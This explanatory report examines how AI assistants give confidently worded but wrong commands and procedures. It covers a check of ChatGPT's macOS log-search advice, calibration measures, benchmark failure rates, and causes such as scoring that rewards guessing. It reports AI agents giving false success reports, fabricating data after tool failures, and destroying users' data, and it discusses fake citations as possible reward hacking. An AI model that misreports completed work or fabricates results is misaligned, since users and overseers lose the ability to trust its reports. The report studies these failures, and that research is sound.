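# Overconfident Wrong Instructions from AI Assistants, and How Confidence Signals Mislead the People Who Follow Them

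## What counts as an overconfident wrong instruction?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer practical questions with procedural instructions. A procedural instruction is a step, or an ordered set of steps, that someone carries out to reach a goal. It can be as short as a single command to paste or a setting to change. Some assistants also work as agents, which run commands and edit files themselves over many steps. Some of the instructions assistants give are wrong, and a wrong one often reads exactly like a right one. Research therefore covers both how often the instructions fail and whether anything in the answer helps people recognize the wrong ones.

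### A search for malware on a Mac

In March 2026 Howard Oakley, who writes about how macOS works, examined ChatGPT's advice on finding out whether a Mac has had malware. His article, The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?*, covers four procedures that ChatGPT wrote out and a fifth that it offered, all using Terminal, the Mac's window for typed commands. Oakley found that none of them did what ChatGPT claimed. The first command, for instance, supposedly read "Apple's internal security logs", which don't exist. It searched the Mac's general log instead and returned 1,505 entries, far too many and too loosely related to malware to be useful.

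One of the five was meant to find malware that the Mac had removed. The user was to type `log show --predicate 'eventMessage CONTAINS "remediat"' --last 365d`, which searches the past 365 days of macOS log messages for the letters "remediat", as in "remediated" or "remediation". ChatGPT then wrote, "If nothing prints, no malware has been removed in the last year."

The command's syntax is valid. According to the manual page for *log*, the `--last` option takes a number of minutes, hours or days, so Terminal accepts 365 days. But the log does not go back that far, because macOS trims it by size rather than age. Oakley explains in The Eclectic Light Company's *Get more from your Mac's log by extending its duration* (2026) that a background process keeps the main log to a little over 500 MB. He checked two of his Macs on 10 March. On the Mac whose log went back further, the log was complete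 for only three or four days. It also held scattered entries from as far back as 11 February, followed by a gap of more than ten days. On the other Mac, the oldest file of the kind macOS keeps longest was four days old.

The next day, Oakley reported in The Eclectic Light Company's *How long does the log keep entries?* (2026) that a fairly complete record now rarely covers more than five days and can cover less than twelve hours. In a short sample he took, about a fifth of the entries disappeared within minutes, apparently because the system never wrote them to disk. An empty result from the "365-day" search therefore can't show whether the Mac detected malware during most of the year. It may not be reliable for the last few days either, because the search counts a detection as real only if the Mac also tried to remove the malware, and Oakley knows of no research supporting that assumption.

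This is one expert's check of one exchange, and it doesn't establish how often ChatGPT or any other assistant fails. Some of the alternatives Oakley recommends are his own free apps. Still, anyone with a Mac can verify the central fact by checking the date of the oldest log file.

### Three faults that can occur separately

"Overconfident" can describe three things. The instruction may be wrong, meaning that someone who follows it as written does not reach the goal. The model's estimate of its chance of being right may be too high. Or the wording may leave the reader surer than the evidence warrants.

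Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose commands of a certain type work six times in ten. A model that estimates a 60% chance of success, and warns the user that the log may hold only a few days of entries, will still be wrong four times in ten, but it won't have misled the user. If the model estimates 99%, it is overconfident even when its command works. If it estimates 60% but writes only "Run this:", its estimate is accurate, but its answer is misleading because it leaves out the uncertainty.

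The instruction in Oakley's example was certainly wrong. It was also worded unconditionally, so a reader who believed it would have been sure of something the search could not show, though Oakley did not test how readers took it. Nobody measured ChatGPT's internal confidence in the 365-day claim, which may have been high or near 50% when it produced that sentence.

Researchers measure a model's own estimate in two main ways, which can give quite different numbers. Verbalised confidence is the probability, or phrase of certainty, that a model gives when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes, which can serve as an unspoken measure of confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in 30 openly available models on eight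 classification tasks. The models rated their answers from 0 to 10. From one question to the next, these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probability each model had assigned to its chosen answer.

A model's wording can also be a poor guide to how consistent its answers are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it makes the same claim when researchers sample its answer repeatedly. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

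People also have trouble telling from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' token probabilities did so about 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

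All of this evidence comes from classification and question answering, and Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). It shows that the three faults can occur separately, but not to what extent they do so in terminal commands.

### Signals of confidence in a procedure

A confidence signal is anything in an answer that a reader uses to judge how likely the answer is to be right. The explicit signals are stated percentages ("I'm 90% sure") and hedges ("this may not work on older versions"). The passages Oakley quotes from ChatGPT contain no percentages and no hedges about the commands. The other signals in a procedure are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary features of clear instructions.

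The most common confidence signal is the plain imperative. "Open Terminal and run" leaves no natural place to express doubt, and readers tend to treat plain statements as certain. Exact flags and file paths suggest that the writer knows the system. In the malware search, `--last 365d` suggests knowledge of how far back the log goes, but macOS accepts the flag whether or not the records exist. Steyvers and colleagues found, again in question answering, that longer explanations also made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

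Predicted output is probably the most persuasive signal, because the advice then seems confirmed when that output appears. Another of ChatGPT's commands in Oakley's test was supposed to verify that the Mac's malware definitions were current. ChatGPT told the user to expect lines such as "XProtectPlistConfigData", and those lines appeared. Oakley's older Mac showed 6,528 of them, but they had no dates or version numbers, so they could not show whether the definitions were current.

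When an agent does the work, the user may see little except its closing report, so the claim that the task is done becomes the main confidence signal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" to mean a report of completion that the state of the system contradicts. In simulated airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% of customer-service agents' failed runs ended in false success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3% of failed runs. Failed runs were a minority of all runs. The difference suggests that independent checking discourages false reports, but only one setting in the study allowed such checking, and Advani does not treat the cause as settled.

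### Why commands differ from factual answers

A command takes effect when the user presses Return, whereas a reader can look up a doubtful fact later or forget it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for a shell (a program that accepts typed commands) driven by ordinary language. It describes normal shell use as a cycle in which the user develops a command, runs it, inspects the system to see whether it had the intended effect, and reverts the changes if it did not. An assistant makes it much easier to develop a command, but Gyawali and colleagues argue that it makes inspecting and reverting harder, because a user who did not work out the command has less idea of where it might go wrong. If the command leaves stray files in a distant folder, the user may not notice until long afterwards.

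The paper's example of an ambiguous request is "Delete all log files in the /logs directory," which doesn't specify whether to include subfolders, hidden files, or files that merely look like logs. Someone writing the command by hand has to decide these points, but someone who asks an assistant may find out how it interpreted the request only after the files are gone. This part of the paper offers an argument without measurements, but it fits Oakley's complaint that few people understand the commands an assistant gives them, and that commands often lack the safeguards built into apps.

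Some effects cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes:

- no effect on anything outside the agent
- restorable, where the exact earlier state can come back
- compensable, where a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost
- hard to recover, where repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort
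- irreversible

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command does not guarantee any of these conditions. In small controlled tests, Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after another person had edited it, and the restoration erased that person's work every time. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program, brought back the files but lost the record of a merge in progress.

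Often the damage also destroys what is needed to repair it. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share a system, gives the example of `DROP DATABASE`, which deletes a database. The contents can be restored only if someone saved a copy before the command ran. Sent emails and completed payments cannot be reversed at all. Agents have already destroyed their users' data.

The malware search is at the harmless end of this scale because reading a log changes nothing. The danger is that a user who then believes a year has passed without malware may stop looking.

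That is the consequence of a silent failure, a step that does not do what was intended but produces no error that the user or agent notices. Command-line tools make silence especially hard to interpret. *Chapter 1. Philosophy* of Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming* includes a "Rule of Silence", under which a program with nothing surprising to report should print nothing. Under its "Rule of Repair", a program that must fail should fail noisily and early. When programs follow both rules, an experienced user can take silence as a sign that nothing went wrong. But the rules do not help when a command runs correctly and answers a different question from the one the user had in mind, as the log search does.

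A silent failure can also produce plenty of output. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query databases, by sending each one plausible mistakes, such as a filter with a slightly wrong name. Eleven of the 15 responded to at least one mistake with a success code and a believable but wrong result. Typically the API ignored the bad filter and counted everything, and the largest count was 691 times too high.

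Such a response contains no sign of the fault, so finding it takes another query. To check a count, Dip and colleagues add the number of records that meet a condition to the number that don't, and confirm that the sum equals the total. The equivalent check for the Mac log is to ask for the date of the oldest entry. Dip and colleagues used database queries rather than shell commands, but an agent that calls an API depends on the reply in much the same way as a person depends on Terminal's output.

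*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) concerns agents that use files, databases and shells. It traces fabricated answers to the moment when an agent accepts faulty data without detecting the problem, before it retries anything. An agent that reports "the data is unavailable" gives someone else a chance to recover, which is lost if it makes up a figure instead.

### Measuring confidence against results

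To show that confidence is too high, researchers need many instructions, a confidence figure for each, and a record of whether each one worked. Calibration is the match between confidence and results. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and a model can have either property without the other.

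Four measures appear throughout this research. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) uses three of them to test whether models can identify insecure code they have written.

- The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the actual success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by confidence, usually ten of equal width. In each band it takes the difference between average confidence and the success rate, ignoring the sign, and then averages the bands according to how many answers each contains.
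- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better.

The fourth, AUROC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

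Suppose an assistant gives ten commands, each with 90% confidence, and six of them work. Average confidence is 0.90 and the success rate is 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. The ECE is also 0.30, because all ten commands fall in one confidence band. For the Brier score, each of the six successes contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four failures contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the average over ten commands is 0.33. Discrimination is at chance, because every command has the same confidence, which gives the user no reason to check one before another.

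The results change if the same ten commands, with the same six successes, carry different confidence figures:

| Confidence given | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% to the six that work, 80% to the four that fail | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1 |

An assistant that attaches 60% confidence to every command and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which command to trust. Siddiq and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated 20 versions of each program and used the share that passed the tests as the confidence for all 20. The expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero, but the confidence couldn't be used to tell good versions of a program from bad ones because it was the same for every version.

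In the last row, by contrast, the percentages are much too high overall, but they put the commands in the right order, so a user who checked the lowest-rated ones first would find all four failures. The ECE is larger than the gap because the working commands received slightly too little confidence and the failing ones far too much. Those errors partly cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE. The two measures are equal when all the errors are in the same direction, as in the first row.

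All four measures depend on what counts as a working command. Oakley's 365-day search ran without an error message but didn't tell the user whether the Mac had removed malware in the past year. The search is a failure if a command has to answer the user's question, but if it only has to run without an error, the search is a success and high confidence in it improves the model's score.

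## How often are assistants' instructions and commands wrong?

About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues cited in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). It ranks fourth among 23 types of request, and Chang and colleagues estimate that it accounts for tens to hundreds of millions of exchanges a day. Computer programming is a separate type, with 4.2% of conversations. A request for a terminal command could fall under either type, so neither figure shows how common such requests are.

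Failure rates vary widely with the model, the kind of instruction and the definition of failure. The largest tests cover instructions for everyday procedures, which nobody carried out. Tests of commands are smaller, but they involve running the commands the model writes.

### Everyday procedures

Chang and colleagues compare a model's steps with a published procedure, because nobody can carry out thousands of recipes and legal procedures to see whether they work. They extracted about 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 as a test, with 500 from each of 14 topics such as food, law and transportation. The model is given the goal, a list of materials and the required number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each one a short sentence.

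A second model then checks the result for critical failures, which are errors serious enough to prevent the goal or make the steps unusable. Different wording or another valid method doesn't count as one. In one test item, the published procedure for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment includes a 30-day wait in which the co-owners can ask to buy the share. A model wrote five orderly steps, from notifying the co-owners to signing the transfer, but omitted the wait, which is a critical failure.

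On this test, GPT-5 avoided critical failures in 68% of procedures, Claude Opus 4.5 in 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%. Even GPT-5 therefore had critical failures in about a third of procedures. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The reliability of those percentages depends on the judge, a small model that Chang and colleagues trained on GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples. Individual annotators agreed with the other annotators 85 to 88% of the time, so the judge is somewhat worse than a trained person. In early trials, many untrained annotators either marked every difference from the published version as critical or missed indisputable failures because the steps read coherently.

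The trained judge passed 81.4% of the procedures that people passed and 20.4% of those that people failed. If it made mistakes at the same rates on GPT-5's procedures, of which it passed 68%, people would pass about 78% of them (solving 0.814x + 0.204(1 − x) = 0.68 for x). Other judges were stricter. The trained judge passed 39% of the procedures by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, while GPT-5 passed 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 20%. The leading models ranked in the same order under every judge, so the test is better at ranking models than at measuring an absolute failure rate.

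Longer answers also score higher. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to raise its score, it reached 49% with a reward for staying close to the length of the published procedure and 67% without one. Without the reward, its answers were about 50% longer than the published procedures. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the extra gain to length. Length can mislead an automated judge, as it misled people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

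None of these figures covers commands. Chang and colleagues removed every procedure that takes place in a website, app or terminal, because such steps are hard to verify without running them and stop working when the interface changes.

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, kept computer tasks. Their test uses 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and the same idea of a critical failure. Two of their examples, both with plans by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, show where the line falls:

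- A user wants to blur the background in Zoom's mobile app. The plan opens the right menu, but then tells the user to choose a replacement picture and never mentions the Blur option. The user can follow every step and still not have a blurred background, so this is a critical failure.
- A user wants to know how long a Linux computer has been running. The wikiHow article gives `uptime -p`, and the plan gives `uptime`. The missing option changes only the format of the output, so the plan passes.

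GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested on StepBench, wrote plans that the judge accepted 92.1% of the time. StepBench is easier than the first test, so its 8% failure rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 32%. It includes procedures of only two steps, for instance, and doesn't require a set number of steps. Qwen3 32B scored 46% on the first test and 74% on StepBench. StepBench's judge is about as reliable as the first test's, agreeing with people 82.5% of the time. Annotators checked 200 of the edited wikiHow procedures that serve as its standard and found 81.5% correct.

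The 92.1% may also be too high because the models were trained on many of the articles. Rahmani and colleagues also tried 214 procedures published in 2026. After they matched the two sets by topic and length, the share of valid plans was an average of 16.2 percentage points lower for the newer procedures across all the models. They don't treat this as proof of memorization, since the two sets differ in other ways. But people often want help with software that has just changed, and the newer procedures may be the fairer test for them.

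Writing a valid plan is also different from understanding one. Rahmani and colleagues gave the models all the correct steps in shuffled order and asked for the original sequence. GPT-5.6 Sol restored it for 63.0% of procedures overall, 86.8% of those with two steps and 33.1% of those with nine or more. This measure is strict because some steps can be reordered without harm, and the model's answers for the long procedures were usually close to the original. More worryingly, when one step had been replaced with a step from another procedure on a similar topic, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the wrong step only 66.5% of the time, although it had been told that every procedure contained one.

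### Single shell commands

Commands are easier to test than recipes because researchers can run them. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, a study by Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens at KU Leuven in Belgium, tested 22 models on 300 tasks in Bash, the language of the standard Linux command line. All were open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, which an organization might use to keep its data in-house. Each task described a goal in ordinary language and had two known solutions. The researchers ran the models' commands in an isolated copy of Linux and compared the printed output or file changes with those of the known solutions. They excluded 12 tasks they couldn't score reliably.

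Qwen3 14B did best, solving 82% of the tasks. With the same prompt, the average across models was 61%, and the weakest model solved 8%. These figures probably overstate how often the first command a user sees would be correct, because a model had three turns at each task and saw the output of its earlier commands before trying again. However, it had to succeed in at least two of three separate attempts, so a single lucky answer didn't count.

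Giving the models documentation did not reliably help. When the researchers automatically retrieved two manual pages for each task and added them to the prompt, the average fell to 56%. Retrieval found a relevant page in only 23% of cases. Models did 3.6% better with a relevant page and 6.4% worse with irrelevant ones. Even when the researchers used the known solution to pick the right pages, the average was only 62%.

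Worked examples reduced the average more, to 37%. The software had cut off more than half of them to save space, and models sometimes tried to finish the truncated example instead of doing the task. Irrelevant examples also led models to choose the wrong tool, such as `ln` instead of `cp`. The `cp` command copies a file, while `ln` creates a link to the existing one. The link can look like a copy, but a later change to the original may also change the supposed copy. This is another silent failure that the user may not discover until they need the copy.

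Jacobs and colleagues also point out that earlier scoring systems would have given full marks to `ls;rm -rf /etc` on a task that asked for a list of files. The command lists the files, then deletes the folder that holds most of the system's settings. They monitor much more of the system, but they still score tasks that should only print something by the output alone, so a command can count as correct while doing something the user never asked for.

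### Longer jobs in a terminal

The KU Leuven tasks usually need a single command. Jacobs and colleagues did not use Terminal-Bench, a harder test, because they expected small models to solve too few of its tasks for the results to be informative.

Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can complete a whole job through a command line. In the original design, each task has its own isolated system, a human-verified solution and tests of the agent's result. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives the example of repairing a webpage whose layout shifts as it loads. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, which also cover machine learning, science, security, hardware and media. According to Terminal-Bench, an agent has up to eight hours for each task.

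Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best model, with a score of 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Progress has been fast. Among models released in September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's cheaper Terra model went from 21.5% to 50.3% between versions 5.6 and 6.1.

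If an assistant fails a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, that doesn't mean a third of its commands are wrong. The benchmark's developers choose tasks that current models find difficult, and in version 4.0 they dropped two because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. The choice of tasks can affect the score more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 33.8% in Terminal-Bench 3.0.

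The errors that remain in version 4.0 mostly occur when a model refuses the task or exceeds its output limit, so some of the failures aren't wrong commands. Successes can also hide mistakes, because an agent that types five bad commands, reads the error messages and finds a sixth that works gets full credit. Someone who pastes one command from a chat window doesn't get that chance to correct it unless they give the error message to the assistant.

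How often a model is wrong also depends on how much it reasons before answering. On an internal OpenAI set of prompts meant to induce errors, GPT-6.1 Terra answered 16.7% wrongly at its low reasoning setting, about four times the 4.3% at its maximum. For the previous Terra, the figures were 53.6% and about 22%. Because of how the prompts were chosen, these are not error rates for everyday use, and the prompts are not specifically requests for commands.

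### Configuration files and invented names

An assistant's instruction can also be a file to save. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, asked seven models to turn written password rules into `pwquality.conf`, the file where Linux stores requirements such as minimum length. They generated five files for each set of rules and compared them with a correct version written by hand.

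The most harmful errors were small. A model from Cohere sometimes wrote `minlen 8` where the file needs `minlen=8`. For one set of rules, it left out equals signs in three of the five files, and Linux would have enforced none of the requested policy from those three. An invalid value was just as harmful. When the researchers set the minimum length to text instead of a number, the first attempt to change a password produced an error. On the next attempt, Linux ignored the whole file, including the correct lines, and used its default rules.

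Completely invented settings did less damage. For example, Linux skipped the nonexistent `check_userpass` and enforced the valid lines around it. But an administrator may believe the invented line does something. If it was the only line meant to enforce a rule, the system doesn't enforce that rule and gives no warning.

Vaidya and colleagues measured accuracy setting by setting, which can hide these differences. A file with every value right but one equals sign missing would score well, even though it would enforce nothing. The older model Bloom returned only blank files and still scored well, because Linux applies its defaults when a file is blank, and some of the test policies required little more than those defaults.

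As in the KU Leuven study, documentation helped little. When Vaidya and colleagues added a link to the official manual, only OpenAI's o3-mini became more accurate, while the others stayed the same or got worse. All seven models are old and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but Linux handles a malformed file the same way whichever model wrote it.

Models also invent the names of software packages. A command such as `pip install`, followed by a name, downloads the package with that name from a public registry. If no such package exists, the command stops with an error and the user loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker notices that models tend to suggest a certain name and registers it, the same command that used to fail will install the attacker's code and report success.

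### How errors add up over many steps

A procedure fails if any essential step fails, so long procedures need very reliable steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
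|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a ten-step procedure to work 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The 95% in this example is close to what Chang and colleagues found for everyday procedures. Within a topic, each additional step reduced GPT-5's odds of avoiding a critical failure by about 15%. One more step would lower its average success rate from 68% to about 64%, roughly the same drop as adding a step that works 95% of the time. Each step reduced the odds by 19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect may come from having to write a longer answer rather than from the difficulty of the task.

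The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose an assistant describes the right version of an app 95% of the time and an old version otherwise, and that its ten steps are all correct for the right version and all wrong for the old one. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but now so is the whole procedure. Outdated knowledge can cause errors like this, because one wrong assumption can make every step that depends on it wrong.

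At the opposite extreme, errors never occur together. If each of the ten steps fails in a different 5% of procedures, half of all procedures contain an error. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 50% to 95% for the whole procedure, and the 60% figure holds only if errors are independent. Researchers have to test whole procedures to learn the real rate.

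An early mistake can also cause later ones. If a command moves the user to the wrong folder, a correct command to delete old files will delete the wrong ones. This makes the outcome worse but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because the run was already flawed after the first mistake.

If the user or agent notices and fixes half of all errors before moving on, steps that start at 95% reliability are in effect 97.5% reliable, and the chance that ten of them all succeed rises from about 60% to about 78%. This gain depends on noticing the error. A missing package or a misspelled option usually produces a message that someone can act on, but after a silent failure the user goes on to the next step.

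## Why do assistants state wrong instructions with assurance?

Researchers have proposed causes for different parts of the problem. Gaps in a model's training text help explain why an instruction is wrong. The way developers score and train models helps explain why a model gives an instruction instead of saying it doesn't know, and why it doesn't include a warning. Most of the direct evidence comes from factual questions and citations, and none of the studies below traced a particular wrong command to a single cause.

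### The wording of manuals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It presumably learns about commands and settings largely from manuals, tutorials and help pages, which use plain imperatives such as "Open Settings" or "Run this command." A manual's author usually has good reason to express no doubt, because the instruction worked on the version the manual describes. A model can reproduce the wording without having that reason. It would then use the same assured style for wrong instructions as for right ones.

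This is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. It checked answers from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini to ordinary users' security questions. The answers tended to overstate what products could do, for instance by recommending VPNs, which encrypt a user's connection, as protection against phishing. Prakash and colleagues tentatively suggest that marketing material influenced the models. If so, a model can pick up the tone of its sources along with their content.

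Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that points the other way in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where they counted expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's") and hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Base models, which have only been pretrained, used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models further trained with human ratings used more expressions of certainty than hedges. So models do learn from pretraining text how to express doubt, at least when asked how sure they are, as they were here. But the comparison leaves out plain statements, which contain neither kind of expression, and most commands take that form. A more direct test would count how often base models and finished assistants attach warnings to the same commands.

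### Outdated, mixed and missing knowledge

Software keeps changing after a model's training text ends, so the model's instructions can be out of date. Prakash and colleagues collected 900 questions from more than 50 sources, such as government agencies and software companies, and compared AI models' answers with official guidance. The models did well on general knowledge but made errors that included outdated advice on passwords. Those models are now old, and the study looked for patterns of error without measuring how common each one was. More recently, StepBench scores were lower on procedures published in 2026, though memorization of the older articles may explain some or all of the drop.

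A model can also give a wrong instruction by combining details that are each correct in a different context. For example, the `sed` command edits text, and its `-i` option changes a file in place. On a Mac, the user has to follow `-i` with a suffix for a backup copy or an empty pair of quotation marks. On Linux, the suffix is optional. Tutorials for both systems are correct, but a command written for one system can fail on the other, and the reader couldn't tell this from its wording.

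Some wrong instructions that people blame on old training text have another cause. In a thread titled *Google AI Overview hallucinating Hugo options?*, on the forum for Hugo, a program that builds websites, a user described searching for a way to show how long a build takes. The AI-written summary above Google's search results recommended `hugo --time serve`, which didn't work. One reply suggested that such models can't keep up with the latest news. Another said that Hugo had never had a `--time` option, so the summary had invented it. A user who sees only the command can't tell whether the developers removed the option or it never existed.

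Why would a model invent an option at all? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining produces such errors even if every document in the training text is correct. The four researchers, three of them from OpenAI, start from the observation that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

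error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures one form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

A question about the birthday of someone the training text never mentions has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know." A model that gives every date the same probability can't tell valid answers from wrong ones, so it misclassifies them half the time, and δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99%, when the model writes a date. (The actual rate is 364 in 365.) Facts that the training text mentions only once are nearly as hard. In the simplified setting that Kalai and colleagues analyze, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

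An option that appears only in one release note resembles a birthday that appears only in one obituary, although Kalai and colleagues didn't apply the proof to commands. Unlike birthdays, option names follow patterns, because programmers tend to choose names that describe what the option does. These patterns help a model guess correctly, but they also make its wrong guesses look right. For example, a programmer might well have used the name `--time` for an option that shows the build time.

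### Questions that assume the answer exists

The question "Which option shows the build time?" assumes that there is one. It is phrased to be answered with a name, even though the helpful reply may be that no such option exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that in November 2025 they asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth," Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy." All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

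A larger experiment on citations shows how much the form of a request can matter. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, and the rest had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third had none, so any citation for that last group had to be false.

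Naboulsi compared answers to the same questions with and without a request for citations. The request raised the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Asking for citations also led to more invention than asking for a longer answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the originally planned one. So longer answers account for only part of the effect.

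By analogy, a request for a command or an option would push a model to supply one whether or not it exists. Neither experiment tested this, and most of Naboulsi's questions did have a real source, so the result is more about requests for a certain kind of item than about false assumptions. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and almost never declined to answer. Larger models can do better when the prompt allows them to decline. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Ren and colleagues in which leading 2026 models never declined to answer science problems at first, but declined 27.3% of the time after the researchers added instructions that discouraged shortcuts and permitted declining.

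### Scoring that rewards guessing

The proof about pretraining does not imply that a finished assistant must guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never produce a falsehood if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could train models to behave more like this, and to some extent they do, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against them.

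Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know." A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it answers and zero if it doesn't, and guessing remains the better choice however small the chance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave a little. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and succeeds if its code passes the tests. Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work described earlier, also counts a refusal as a failure.

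Their remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the test's designers want a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. They can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, a model that answers can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t.

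For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining. The table gives the expected score for three chances of being right.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
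| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, every score in the table is positive. Developers who select a model for its score in that column reward a 30% guess the same way as a 95% one, only less often.

Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a simple safeguard, using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of the time. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some right ones.

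| Model | Accuracy without → with the safeguard | Score with a 1-point penalty, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
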